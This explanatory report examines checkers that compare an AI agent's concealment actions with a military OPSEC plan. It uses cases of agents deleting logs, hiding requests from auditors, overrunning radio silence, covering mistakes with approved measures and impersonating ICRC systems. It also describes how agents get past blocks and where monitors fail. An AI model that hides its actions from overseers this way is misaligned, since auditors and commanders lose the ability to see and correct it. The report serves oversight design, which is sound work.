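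The routing log shows where each supply message went. Deleting it protects the routes and destinations, and the agent might give this as its reason. However, no measure in the plan approves deleting anything, and no standing brigade rule allows it. The auditor would normally use this log, so the checker also reports that the auditor can no longer see it.

The false messages are meant to mislead the enemy about where supplies are going. The fourth measure lets the agent change the timing of real convoys, which makes their true pattern harder to read. Invented convoys are military deception, which needs its own approval, so the flag should go to the command's deception officer as well as the commander.

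The radio silence matched its record until 04:00 but has now continued for half an hour past that time. The encryption measure lasts until the operation ends, but the checker can't apply that end time to the radio silence. The overrun could be the most urgent of the four flags, since a battalion halfway across a river may need to call for artillery. If the crossing started late, though, the time in the plan may be wrong and the commander may still want the silence.

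### Older checks of the same kind

Computer security has a close precedent for this, called specification-based intrusion detection. An expert writes down what a program may do, such as which files it may open, and the system reports anything else. Researchers developed this approach in the 1990s, at first for Unix programs that run with administrator rights. Most other intrusion detection systems look for either signs of known attacks or statistically unusual activity.

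This method can detect an attack that nobody has seen before, and it doesn't raise an alarm just because an action is rare. That suits concealment, since nobody could list in advance every improper way for an agent to hide something. Writing the specification takes an expert's time, but an OPSEC plan reduces this problem because the staff writes one anyway. The method also misses misuse that stays within the specification, so an agent that misused an approved measure without violating the limits in any of its fields would pass.

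Businesses use a related method called conformance checking. It is part of process mining, which studies how organizations work by using the records their computer systems keep. An analyst starts with a model of a process, which might require someone to approve an order before anyone pays for it. Software then finds the closest fit between the model and a log of what happened. Each mismatch is either a step in the log that the model doesn't allow, such as a second payment, or a required step missing from the log, such as the approval.

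Actions can depart from an OPSEC plan by adding a step, as when an agent deletes a routing log without the plan calling for it, or by omitting one, as when a unit forgets to encrypt its messages. Analysts often run conformance checks on old records, which would suit a review after the operation. Intrusion detection usually runs while the system is working. The river crossing would need similar live checks, because a report about the radios would be of little use the next day.

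### Systems that hold AI agents to rules

Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that check an AI agent's actions against written rules. None deals with concealment or military plans, but they show how checking actions against a plan could work and how well it might perform.

In AgentSpec, each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent preparing to transfer money. The check is a condition, for instance that the recipient isn't a family member. If the condition holds, the software may stop the agent, ask the user, have the agent reconsider or carry out a preset action. The software examines a proposed action before the agent executes it, which takes milliseconds.

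AgentSpec allows any action its rules don't mention, so a concealment check would have to reverse this default. One general rule could do that. It would trigger on any concealment action, check for a matching record, and ask a person if there is none. Wang and colleagues give a similar, narrower rule for websites, which treats any address not on an approved list as untrusted.

AgentSpec used handwritten rules to stop more than 90 percent of unsafe actions by an agent that runs code. It prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of robot tasks. However, the researchers wrote the rules for the code agent from descriptions of the risks in the test itself. A planner who writes records before an operation doesn't know what the agent will try, so these results are probably better than a staff could expect.

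He and colleagues later tested AgentSpec against their own system, Soteria, using four newer models. The tasks involved airline reservations, retail orders and work with files and documents. With AgentSpec, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule ranged from 46.5 to 93 percent, depending on the model and the tasks. Sometimes this was slightly worse than having no safeguard. A team testing a competitor's system may not get its best performance, but the range suggests that success in one setting is a poor predictor of success in another.

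Soteria has the agent write a plan for its task before starting work. A program then checks mathematically whether every path through the plan obeys the rules. One rule, for example, lets the agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights. If the plan fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. During the task, a monitor also checks each tool call, since the agent may depart from its plan.

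Across 207 tasks, agents using Soteria never broke a rule. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. The completion rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 90.4 percent of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5 percent for the best alternative. The file and document tasks were harder. Without safeguards, the same model finished 30.2 percent of them, but only 11.6 percent without a violation. With Soteria, it finished 18.6 percent without a violation.

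In Soteria, the agent writes the plan and people supply the rules. An approved OPSEC plan would replace those rules. Before the operation begins, the agent could still list the concealment it expects to use, so that staff could compare the list with the records while there was time to change either one.

Two of Soteria's techniques would help with particular fields. It can track where data came from, which lets it require that a refund be based on the reservation the agent looked up. A concealment checker could use this to find out whether an encrypted message contains figures from the fuel plan. Soteria can also enforce duties that fall due later, such as reading a file back after writing to it. This would help with the radios, because leaving them off at 04:00 creates no new log entry, so the checker would need a record that someone was supposed to switch them on.

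Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent can take only the steps in its plan. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. The strict mode blocks the harmless lookup because it isn't in the plan, while the normal mode allows it because it breaks no rule. A concealment check would hold the agent to its plan only when it conceals something, so a logistics agent could look up whatever it needed. This makes it important to identify concealment correctly, because the checker wouldn't compare any other action with the plan.

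The system closest to the matching rule, and the simplest, comes from Reddy and colleagues, who placed short programs called gates between an airline agent and its booking system. Each gate takes a proposed change and the current records as input and returns yes or no, without using a language model. The booking system itself would carry out changes that the airline's policy forbade. In 78 percent of the agent's failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error. Improper concealment would often produce no error either, because computer systems let anyone with the right permissions delete logs.

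With four gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42 percent, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat test with three times as many runs. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, an old and weak model. In a smaller test with the more capable GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

The gates varied greatly in quality. One checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Another checked baggage allowances, and only two of its 42 blocks were correct. Both always gave the same answer for the same facts, so consistency didn't guarantee that a rule was correct. A staff would have to test each OPSEC record separately, because one bad record could go unnoticed in a good average.

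Reddy and colleagues point out that gates work only for rules that a program can decide from recorded facts. A program can usually check whether a measure is carried out within the approved period and by someone on the approved list. It may not be able to check whether the information being concealed is the information the plan protects, particularly if the plan describes it vaguely.

### Flagging or blocking

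A checker can block an action, flag it (report it but let it go ahead), or hold it until a person decides, as AgentSpec does when it prompts the user.

Blocking would be safer than flagging for the routing log, since a flag can't restore a deleted file. But the systems above come mostly from settings where doing nothing is usually harmless. If an airline's agent wrongly refuses to cancel a booking, the customer has to wait. But a checker that wrongly blocks concealment can give information away. If it blocked approved radio silence, the battalion's radios would stay on and the enemy could hear them. If it blocked encryption, the fuel order would go out unencrypted or not at all.

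Holding an action for a person to review avoids some of these mistakes. In the test of AgentSpec with a code-running agent, the rules flagged 333 runs. The researchers reviewed them and let 58, about one in six, go ahead as harmless. Automatic blocking would have stopped all 58. But review requires someone to be available to answer, which is less certain during, for example, a river crossing at four in the morning.

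Blocking can also interfere with the rest of the agent's work. With AgentSpec, the robot agent's completion rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. Reddy and colleagues describe an airline task in which a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found an acceptable alternative and failed all five attempts. Dantas and colleagues report a more extreme result from another study of agents that handle transactions. Blocking stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This result comes from a single study, and the reviewers give most of the field's main findings their lowest rating for certainty. Still, it is a reason for a checker to report repeated blocked attempts together, since an agent that can't hide something in one way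 may try another.

It helps if the checker explains what the agent may do instead. Soteria shows a blocked agent the remaining steps of its plan, and the airline gates give a reason for each refusal. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement they report may come from the explanations rather than the blocking. For the withheld request, a checker could tell the agent to restore the auditor's access and let the request itself go through.

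The choice between flagging and blocking should probably depend on the action. The brigade could hold deletions and false messages until someone approves them, because waiting does little harm and the damage is hard to undo. It could let the radio silence continue but alert the battalion commander immediately and let him decide when to switch the radios on. For encryption with an unapproved key, it might be enough to flag the action and demand the key.

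The staff also has to decide what happens if the checker breaks down. When one of the airline gates has a software error, it lets the action through, so that a fault doesn't stop the agent's work. That would be sensible for radio silence, but the brigade might prefer that a broken checker block deletions.

### What OPSEC already measures

OPSEC staffs already use *measures of performance* to check whether units carry out the approved measures properly. *Measures of effectiveness* indicate whether the approved measures work against the adversary. In both terms, "measure" means a yardstick rather than a way of hiding something.

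The Joint Chiefs of Staff's examples of performance measures include the number of spot checks on credentials, the number of social media sites that staff monitor, and whether documents carry the right security markings. Their examples of effectiveness measures include fewer attempts to draw information out of personnel and no reaction from an adversary when the force mobilizes.

In the river crossing, the agent would do well on measures of performance because it encrypted the fuel order, kept the request off the unclassified system, varied the convoy's time and kept the radios silent for the full 12 hours. Those measures would not show the excluded auditor, the deleted log or the extra half hour of silence.

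Measures of effectiveness could even count improper concealment in the agent's favor. If the false convoy messages confused the enemy, he would be less likely to react to the real preparations, and the staff would take this as a sign that its security measures were working. Deleting the log might also count in the agent's favor if it kept the routes from a spy in the headquarters.

In conformance checking terms, a staff uses measures of performance to find steps that the plan requires but the log lacks, and would use the proposed check to find logged concealment that the plan doesn't approve. It could use the same six-field records for both, and report that the battalion kept radio silence for the required 12 hours and then for 30 minutes more. But the staff would need much more detailed data than it collects now. A count of encrypted messages is enough to judge performance, but finding redirected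 concealment requires knowing who could read each message.

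## Which concealment would the check catch, and which would it let through?

The check would let some improper concealment through even if the plan were clear, the log were complete, and the checker passed an action only when a single approved measure matched it on every field. This would often happen because the plan permits more than the commander intended or had the right to approve.

### A new method against the enemy

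An agent may find a way to hide from the enemy that nobody on the staff considered. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defense technology company, describe an example in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). IHL is international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. In the example, an agent defends a military network and learns by trial and error to minimize successful attacks. In past data, attackers strike systems belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) less often than others. The agent can already set up decoys, fake systems that mislead attackers, so it disguises the military network as the ICRC's.

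The example is hypothetical but plausible, since OpenAI's Astra model already posed as invented people in the UK government's tests.

Kwik and Wiese conclude that this disguise would breach Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, even if the operators neither intended nor foresaw it and even if it fooled nobody. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but it is bound by the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which also restrict use of the red cross emblem. A purely defensive network can probably pose as a civilian one lawfully, because the law mainly forbids feigning civilian status to kill, injure or capture someone. Lawyers disagree about posing as the enemy's network, and about whether a domain name or internet address counts as a protected sign.

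If the plan contains no decoys, the checker will flag the false ICRC network as unlisted concealment, which requires no knowledge of the law of war. But it would return the same verdict if the agent merely renamed a server to hide its purpose. Someone with legal training would have to review the flags to see that the false network was far more serious.

The result is worse if the plan approves decoys. Suppose a measure lets the network defense section set up decoys to hide the brigade's supply servers from the enemy until the operation ends, with no further conditions. The false ICRC network then matches that measure on every field. This harms the ICRC, whose real systems become less safe once attackers stop trusting its emblem, but the record has no field for harm to outsiders.

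A planner could prevent this by adding a condition on what a decoy may imitate. In the Lieber Institute article, Kwik and Wiese recommend a similar limit during training, with people deciding which domains, signs and addresses the agent may not copy. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult because the agent has many possible actions. For an OPSEC plan, listing the identities a decoy may use would be safer, since lawyers haven't settled which online signs the law protects.

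### Approved methods turned on the agent's own side

The check should work best when an agent uses an approved method to hide something from a friendly monitor. In the river crossing, the agent withheld the supply request from the auditor, which failed the check because the measure didn't name the auditor. People also hide things from their own side this way, sometimes unintentionally, as a 2025 case shows.

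On 15 March 2025, about two hours before US strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth posted launch times and aircraft types in a group chat on Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom an official had added by mistake. One participant had set the messages to delete automatically after a time.

The joint doctrine lists encryption as a sample measure, but Defense Department policy bans the use of unapproved apps such as Signal for nonpublic information, with limited exceptions. Federal law and department policy also require officials who use a private account for government business to copy each record to an official account within 20 days. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that Hegseth had broken the messaging policy, and that he and his office had broken the records rules. When his staff took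 screenshots on 27 March, 12 days after the strikes, the strike messages had already disappeared. A department lawyer attributed the failure to Hegseth's workload and travel but provided no supporting documents.

The investigators had to rely partly on the transcript published by The Atlantic, the journalist's magazine. The app had failed to keep the strike details from an outsider, and its deletion setting had left the department's own investigators without part of the official record.

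A checker would have had two reasons to flag an agent that behaved this way. The app would fail a condition requiring approved systems, and the deletion setting would fail on the "kept from" field if the plan named the records staff as friendly monitors. An approved app with the same setting would still fail on that field. Neither verdict would depend on why the participant turned on automatic deletion. The checker would need to raise the flag as soon as someone turned on the setting, because the messages would be gone after 20 days.

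The investigators in this case asked for the messages on 30 April, 46 days after the strikes. A planner listing friendly monitors will probably think of the commander and the auditor, who are there during the operation, but may forget the investigators and courts that need evidence months later. If the list leaves them out, an agent could destroy the evidence they need and still pass the check. The simplest remedy is to add the office that keeps the records to the list, because anything hidden from a later investigator will usually be missing from that office's files too.

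### Measures that silence everyone

Some measures, such as radio silence, necessarily hide things from friendly monitors. Under the Navy's "River City" conditions, a ship restricts outgoing email, phone calls and internet use. These limits could stop an agent's report to an auditor ashore as well as a sailor's message home.

The U.S. Navy checks its own communications for security lapses, and gave notice of this in April 2026 in its *2026 Communications Security (COMSEC) Monitoring Notification* (2026). Someone listening for careless disclosures misses little when a ship goes quiet, since fewer messages could disclose anything. The auditor misses more when an agent goes quiet, because he needs to know what it did during that time.

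If the measure names only the enemy, the checker will flag every period of silence, so the planner also has to name the friendly monitors who will hear nothing. But this can permit much more than he intended. Suppose the agent orders the wrong fuel during the silence and never reports it. The plan allowed the agent to withhold reports from the auditor, so the checker won't flag the missing report.

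A better record would allow the agent to delay a report but not to omit it. The agent would write each report at the usual time, store it and send it when the silence ended. The checker could then confirm that the agent wrote each report and sent it on time. Some monitors wouldn't have to wait, because the agent could reach them another way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list flashing lights, flags, landlines and couriers among the sample measures for controlling radio emissions, so a ship under radio silence could still signal a nearby ship.

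The delay still means that if the agent makes a harmful decision during the silence, the auditor will learn of it too late to intervene. The check would let this concealment through because the commander accepted the delay when he approved the measure. He could reduce the risk by limiting what the agent may do on its own until the silence ends.

### Gaps that add up

The checker evaluates each action separately, so it could pass a series of actions that together leave a monitor unable to tell what is happening. A monitor usually has several sources of information. The plan may reasonably call for interrupting any one of them, because the monitor can use the others, but the rule doesn't account for how many are left. This can happen without the agent intending it, since different planners may have written the measures for different units without noticing their combined effect.

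Security staffs already know this problem from protecting information, since an adversary can piece minor facts together. The DoD Office of Inspector General notes that an official with authority to classify information may decide that a combination of unclassified facts needs classification.

A staff could apply the same reasoning to its own monitors. For each one, the planner would list a few questions that the monitor must always be able to answer. The brigade's auditor, for example, might need to know what the brigade ordered, who approved it and where it went. The checker would regularly test whether the sources for those answers were still available, and raise a flag if they weren't, even if every action had passed. A program would find it harder to tell whether the auditor could make sense of what remained, so the auditor should be able to raise the flag himself.

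### When the plan itself approves too much

The checker compares the agent's actions with the plan, but it has no standard for judging the plan itself. If a commander approves concealment that he has no right to approve, an agent that carries it out will pass. Two of the sample measures from the Joint Chiefs of Staff show how this could happen by accident.

One sensible sample measure is to conceal budgetary transactions, supply requests and arrangements for services that would reveal preparations for an operation. But the entry doesn't specify who must not see the transactions, and the people most likely to examine them are the force's own accountants and auditors. If a planner entered "everyone outside the operations staff" in the "kept from" field, an agent that hid spending from the auditor would match the plan.

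The other calls for "adequate policy and procedures" for destroying documents by shredding, burning or another approved method. It covers how to destroy documents, while other rules determine which ones. A planner in a hurry might shorten it to "shred documents after use", which drops the reference to policy and could easily cover documents that the force has to keep. The Defense Department's definition of a record explicitly includes logistics material from wartime operations, so an agent's supply requests and routing logs would often count as records.

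Both measures have proper uses, and the joint doctrine doesn't suggest using them against auditors. But neither entry makes an exception for auditors or records, so a planner who copied the entries would have to add one.

Law and policy set limits that apply whatever the plan approves. For example, the Army's February 2019 field manual on military deception forbids deception that targets, misleads or tries to influence the US government, Congress, the US public or the US news media, "explicitly or implicitly". The Federation of American Scientists, which quotes the rule, adds that legal staff review all deception activities for this risk. The 2017 joint publication on deception is not public, and the Army may have revised its manual since 2019, so staff should check the current wording.

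The brigade's auditor is part of the US government, so a deception plan that required false entries in his records would break this rule. The rule is harder to apply to false messages meant for the enemy, because an American reporter might also see them. It covers only deception, and an agent that left a fact out of a report to Congress would not necessarily be deceiving anyone, though it might break some other rule.

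A different limit applies to classified information. Executive Order 13526, issued in December 2009, forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error. The DoD Office of Inspector General was still applying the order in December 2025, but a president can amend it at any time, so a staff should also check that this clause is still in force. The clause restricts classification, whereas OPSEC mainly protects unclassified facts, so it probably wouldn't apply to an agent that kept an embarrassing but unclassified fact off a shared system.

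Federal records duties apply more broadly, because they cover both classified and unclassified records. They needn't conflict with secrecy, since an official can keep a record without publishing it. The 20-day rule applies to officers and employees, so the people who run an agent would presumably have to copy its messages.

A match with the plan would establish that the commander had approved an action, but the action could still be unlawful, because permission under one rule doesn't guarantee permission under another. In the Signal case, for example, the Inspector General concluded that Hegseth had the authority to decide whether the strike details needed classification, but that he still broke the policy on messaging apps.

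### A list of what no measure may hide

One remedy is to add a second list, naming records and reporting channels that no measure may hide. For the brigade in the river crossing, it might look like this:

| Always available | Who must be able to see it | How the agent may protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about official business | Records staff | Delete its own copy once the official system has one |
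| Spending and supply requests | Auditor | Keep them off unclassified systems |
| The log of the agent's actions | Commander and auditor | Encrypt it with keys that they hold |
| Reports of suspected violations of law | Legal staff | Send them by a classified channel |

The staff could check the plan against this list before the commander approved it, and a measure that hid spending from the auditor would fail. During the operation, the checker would flag any action that hid an item on the list, even if the action matched an approved measure. The list would also limit the damage from gaps that add up, because these four sources would remain however many others the plan interrupted.

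The list wouldn't prevent the false ICRC network, which hides nothing from the agent's own side, so that would need a separate rule about the identities an agent may use. The list also covers only what its writers remembered to include, so it can't replace the allowlist. It might even encourage an agent to overstep if the agent treated anything not expressly forbidden as permitted, as Astra sometimes did. The agent's instructions should make clear that both lists apply.

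Legal and records staff should probably write the list rather than the operation's planners, since a planner who approved too much concealment might write a matching exception into it. Real exceptions will sometimes be necessary. The Defense Department's messaging policy allows an unapproved app only for emergencies and other critical mission needs, when official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, and when its use serves a government mission. A staff could borrow these conditions, and should also name the person who grants exceptions. The policy is a poor guide on that point, because the department gave the final decision to its chief information security officer in October 2023, but the March 2025 edition doesn't include that procedure.

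The protected channels also have to work. A companion report on messaging and information security by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) summarizes seven earlier reports from 2021 to 2024, one of which concerned Air Force personnel in Romania who tracked military equipment on its way to Ukraine. They sent official information through personal devices and unapproved apps, partly because the Air Force had not given them the equipment to do the job through approved channels. If an agent's only route to the auditor often fails, some of its reports will go missing, and this will look like concealment to the staff.

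A protected channel could itself reveal the operation. Even if the enemy can't read a report, he may notice that someone sent it. A radio message can give away a ship's position, and a sudden rise in encrypted reports to an auditor could suggest that something is about to happen. Every additional reader might also leak the information, or a spy might break into that reader's account.

These risks are a good reason to control when and how reports travel, but they don't justify suppressing them. The agent could encrypt a report so that only the right monitor could open it, then store it until it was safe to send. The 20-day rule already allows some delay in moving records to an official system. If the enemy might be counting messages, the staff could add meaningless data so that a real report stands out less. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest this technique, called padding, as one of their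 technical measures.

The Yemen strikes show that secure reporting can continue during a secret operation. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the commander of US Central Command, which carried out the strikes, sent classified emails for the Secretary and the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the evening before the strikes, about an hour before they began, as they began and at the end of the day. Officials at the command said such updates were not unusual for high-profile missions. But a battalion on a riverbank may not have such a reliable network, and would then have to store more of its reports.

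Storage has its own risks. The enemy might destroy the vehicle carrying the only copy, and an agent told to wait until it is safe might wait indefinitely. Each delay should therefore have a fixed end that only a person can extend. With delays allowed, the list would ensure that monitors eventually saw what happened, but not always in time to stop it.

### Permission and purpose

If an action matches the plan, the commander permitted it, but the match doesn't show why the agent did it. Suppose the logistics agent forgets to book trucks for a convoy and has to send it 90 minutes late. The plan allows the agent to vary convoy times by up to two hours, so it records the delay as a security measure and tells movement control the new time. Every field in the record matches the plan, although the agent may have used the measure to cover up its mistake.

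Some commanders might not mind if the agent used an approved measure to hide a mistake, since the convoy's timing is less predictable, as they wanted, and movement control knows when to expect it. But the agent's purpose helps predict what it will do next, because an agent that uses approved measures to hide its mistakes may also hide them when no measure applies. Purpose can also affect legality. The ban on classifying information to conceal violations depends on why the official classified it, whereas misuse of the Red Cross emblem is a breach whatever the motive. A program could enforce a rule about the emblem much more easily than one that depends on motive.

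The agent's record over many actions could be better evidence of its purpose than its written reasoning. If the agent had booked trucks late for most of the convoys it delayed for security, the commander would have good reason to investigate, even though each delay had passed the check.

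## What happens when the plan is worded vaguely?

An entry in an OPSEC plan can be vague about the action it approves, the information it protects, or the people it keeps that information from. The checker's six-field record has a field for each of these, so anyone who fills in the record from a vague entry has to guess.

Verbs such as "conceal", "limit" and "control" are vague. A unit told to "limit radio use" doesn't know how many calls it may make, and "conceal" could mean encrypting a document, delaying it or destroying it. Nouns can be just as vague. If a measure protects "orders", a logistics agent could take that to mean orders to troops, orders for fuel, or both. "Preparations for the operation" covers nearly everything a brigade does in the week before it moves.

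A vague plan often omits whom the information should be hidden from, and the answer isn't always "the enemy". *JP 3-13.3*, the 2016 joint doctrine, describes the group in Riyadh that planned the air campaign for the 1991 Gulf War, nicknamed the "Black Hole" for its secrecy. The group grew to about 30 members, including British personnel, while most of the US air component's own headquarters didn't learn of the plan until a few hours before the attack. A checker that assumed the plan meant hiding information only from the enemy would have flagged this secrecy, while one that assumed it meant everyone outside the group would have let the planners hide their work from their commander too.

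### One phrase under two readings

US doctrine includes the entry "Conceal the issuance of orders", which doesn't specify a method or whom to hide the orders from. The entry appears in *Operations Security Measures*, a list that seems to be Appendix D of an earlier OPSEC publication, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Pub 3-54*. It is still among the examples in the 2016 edition.

Suppose the brigade planning the river crossing copied this phrase into its plan and also used its agent to distribute orders. On a narrow reading, the agent may use the brigade's approved secure channels to keep the enemy from learning that an order has gone out. On a broad reading, it may do anything that makes it harder for anyone except the recipients to learn of an order.

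| Action | Narrow reading | Broad reading | What the commander would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an order to the battalions by encrypted message | Passes | Passes | Allow it |
| Files an order at once, but holds it for three hours to send with the evening's routine messages | Unlisted | Passes | Allow it |
| Deletes the headquarters' archived copy once the battalions have confirmed receipt | Unlisted, and hides something from the auditor | Passes | Stop it |

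The verdicts on the delayed order and the deleted copy depend on whether the plan is read narrowly or broadly. The delay is sensible if the order isn't urgent, because *JP 3-13.3* lists a sudden rise in message traffic shortly before an operation among the signs that an adversary may notice. The narrow reading therefore raises a false alarm about the delay, while the broad reading lets the agent destroy a record.

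A broader entry lets more misuse pass, while a stricter one flags more actions that the commander would have approved. But the two mistakes in the table come from different parts of the phrase. The delayed order passes only if "conceal" is read broadly, and the deletion also requires a broad audience. A planner who defined the audience as "the enemy, and never the auditor" could leave the action fairly loose and still catch the deletion. If there is time to tighten only one part of an entry, it should probably be the audience.

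### Why planners write this way

Under joint doctrine, planners fit measures to particular vulnerabilities, so the doctrine's examples leave room for adaptation. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps' 2017 manual states more bluntly that measures "can be anything that works". That is sound advice for someone choosing a measure, but it becomes a problem when a planner copies a general example into a plan without choosing anything more specific.

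Planners also write for trained people. A signals officer who reads "conceal the issuance of orders" knows that he still has to file them, that the commander can always see them, and that he can telephone the planner if he isn't sure. Spelling this out would make the plan longer and might annoy him. The staff can't assume that an AI agent will fill the gaps as the officer would, even if it has read a great deal about military practice.

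### Can better wording settle every case?

More careful wording would settle the delayed order and the deleted copy, but it couldn't settle every case in advance. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that most words for things in the world have what he called *open texture*, meaning that nobody can define them in a way that allows for cases nobody has imagined. We may easily tell cats from other animals and still not know whether to call something a cat if it grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness, such as that of "pink", which has familiar borderline cases that a stricter definition can remove.

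The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied a similar idea to rules. In a 1958 article he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by debatable cases, and that someone has to decide those cases when they come up. He later argued that lawmakers can't avoid this because they don't know all the facts that will arise and haven't decided what they would want in the situations they didn't foresee. Both reasons apply to an OPSEC planner. The planner may never have thought about agents holding orders until the evening, and so may have no view on it that better wording could express.

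The check can still work when the plan is worded vaguely, because it doesn't have to give the right answer for every action. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, and a measure that approves encryption clearly doesn't approve deleting a log. An agent's actions are also easier to classify than the things people might bring to a park, because the agent works through a fixed set of software tools and the planner can go through them one by one. Most of the remaining vagueness is then in how the plan describes the information and the audience.

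An agent with a reason to hide something may look for actions that the plan leaves unsettled, whereas park visitors don't usually search for things that might or might not be vehicles. Borderline cases could therefore be much more common than the wording suggests. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the same year, questioned whether the core is as settled as it looks. He asked whether the rule would exclude a working army truck that a group wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but excluding it may not serve the rule's purpose. The late convoy that the logistics agent recorded as a security measure is similar because it matched the plan's wording but not the commander's purpose.

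When a plan's wording has open texture, the checker can still settle clear cases, but a person has to settle the rest. How many cases that leaves for the person depends on the plan and the agent, and can't be worked out through philosophy.

### Turning written policies into rules

Researchers who convert civilian policies into machine-checkable rules run into the same difficulty. *interwhen* (2026), which presents a method for checking a model's work in progress, describes policies as especially hard to check when they contain soft rules such as "respond as soon as possible". *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that rules extracted by language models came close to human baselines, but warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording may produce incomplete or incorrect rules. Its compact rule language may also fail to capture time limits, which would be a serious gap for OPSEC measures.

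Bad translations are hard to notice. Dantas and colleagues describe a problem of false assurance, in which a translation follows the grammar of the formal language but changes the meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) deals with documents on who may do what in places such as hospitals and universities, and describes a system called Text2NGAC. The system's developers deliberately put errors into correct policies, then ran five automatic tests on them. The tests caught only 9.2 percent of the errors because they checked each policy's structure, not the meaning of its rules.

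*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a way to test whether rules written from a policy keep its meaning. The software splits the policy into numbered requirements and writes rules for them. A translator that hasn't seen the original text then describes each rule in ordinary language. The software compares this description with the requirement, which should reveal any difference in meaning.

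This is a good way to find mistranslations, but it would do little to resolve the vagueness of "Conceal the issuance of orders", which a faithful translation would keep. One rule might allow only encryption and another might also allow deletion, and a comparison could accept both as ways of concealing orders. In *interwhen*, a program can prove that the checking code agrees with a formal specification, but a person has to confirm that the specification agrees with the written policy and that its rules don't conflict. For an OPSEC plan, that person would also have to know what the planner meant.

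### Asking a language model to judge

A staff could skip the translation and have a language model compare each action with the plan's own words. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges of this kind on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, worked through 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each model did every task three times under each of four settings, which ranged from no safeguards to a full set, for a total of 2,160 conversations.

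Im scored every conversation against the benchmark's answer key, which gives the correct final state of the database. A judge running on GPT-4.1 mini also read the transcripts, once without the policy and once with it. A program that used no language model checked only whether the agent had changed the database and whether the task called for a change.

When Im asked the judge about the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But its verdicts matched the answer key on only 56.2 percent of conversations, and it passed 92.3 percent of those the key marked as failures.

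Two people then labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. They confirmed 11 cases in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as canceling a booking that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The simple program caught all 11, while the judge passed them all, with or without the policy.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations the people found entirely correct. Its errors shifted mostly from missed misuse to false alarms, as happens when a reader switches from a broad reading of a vague plan to a narrow one.

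The simple program had an advantage in this comparison because it took the one fact it needed, whether the task called for a change, from the answer key. It also missed 25 cases in which the agent made an expected change but got the content or timing wrong, so it would be a poor substitute for a full check. Still, no judge matched the human labels significantly better than the program did, either on whether the agent had handled the task correctly or on whether the agent was right to change the database.

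The disagreement between the human labelers is the most worrying result for anyone with a vague plan. At first, the two people agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in only 65 percent of conversations. After they met, agreed to judge by the final outcome, and labeled the conversations again, the figure rose to 74.2 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.306 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. None of the automatic methods matched the final compliance labels as well as a rule that always answered "compliant". If two careful readers of the same policy disagree this often, there may be no agreed answer for a judge to find.

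### How far the customer-service results carry over

These results are probably too optimistic for OPSEC in one respect. *DRIP-R* (2026), a set of retail tests built around ambiguous policies, describes the policies in the tau series and similar benchmarks as simplified substitutes for real ones, usually short and unambiguous. An OPSEC entry like "Conceal the issuance of orders" is much vaguer than an airline's refund rule, so judges and people would presumably disagree about it more. How agents behave when a task involves several ambiguities at once is also largely unexplored.

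Other differences favor agreement in OPSEC. The two labelers were Im and a product manager at the same organization, whereas OPSEC officers share training and could ask the planner what he meant. The labelers also had to compare a whole conversation with a whole policy. A concealment check covers only whether one action fits one entry, which people may find easier to agree on.

The exact rates won't transfer to OPSEC plans, partly because they varied so much between judges, but the lesson about preparation is more likely to. A program with no understanding of language performed comparably to the judges because someone had already specified whether each task called for a change. For an OPSEC plan, the planner would have to specify beforehand which records the agent may hide from which readers.

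### Forms, examples and a verdict of "unclear"

The simplest remedy is to make every field in the record mandatory, so a planner can't leave the audience blank. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* takes a similar approach to computer access, where the language model only fills in a small fixed template and an ordinary program builds the policy from it. If the brigade's planner had to name an audience, he would probably write "the enemy", and the checker would flag the deleted copy.

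Mandatory fields are a good way to prevent missing information, but they do little to prevent vague or wrong answers. The form could reject "conceal" unless the planner added a method, but a planner in a hurry might type "encrypt, delay, delete" to get past it. Text2NGAC's low test score is a reason for caution, because a policy can be complete and well formed and still be wrong.

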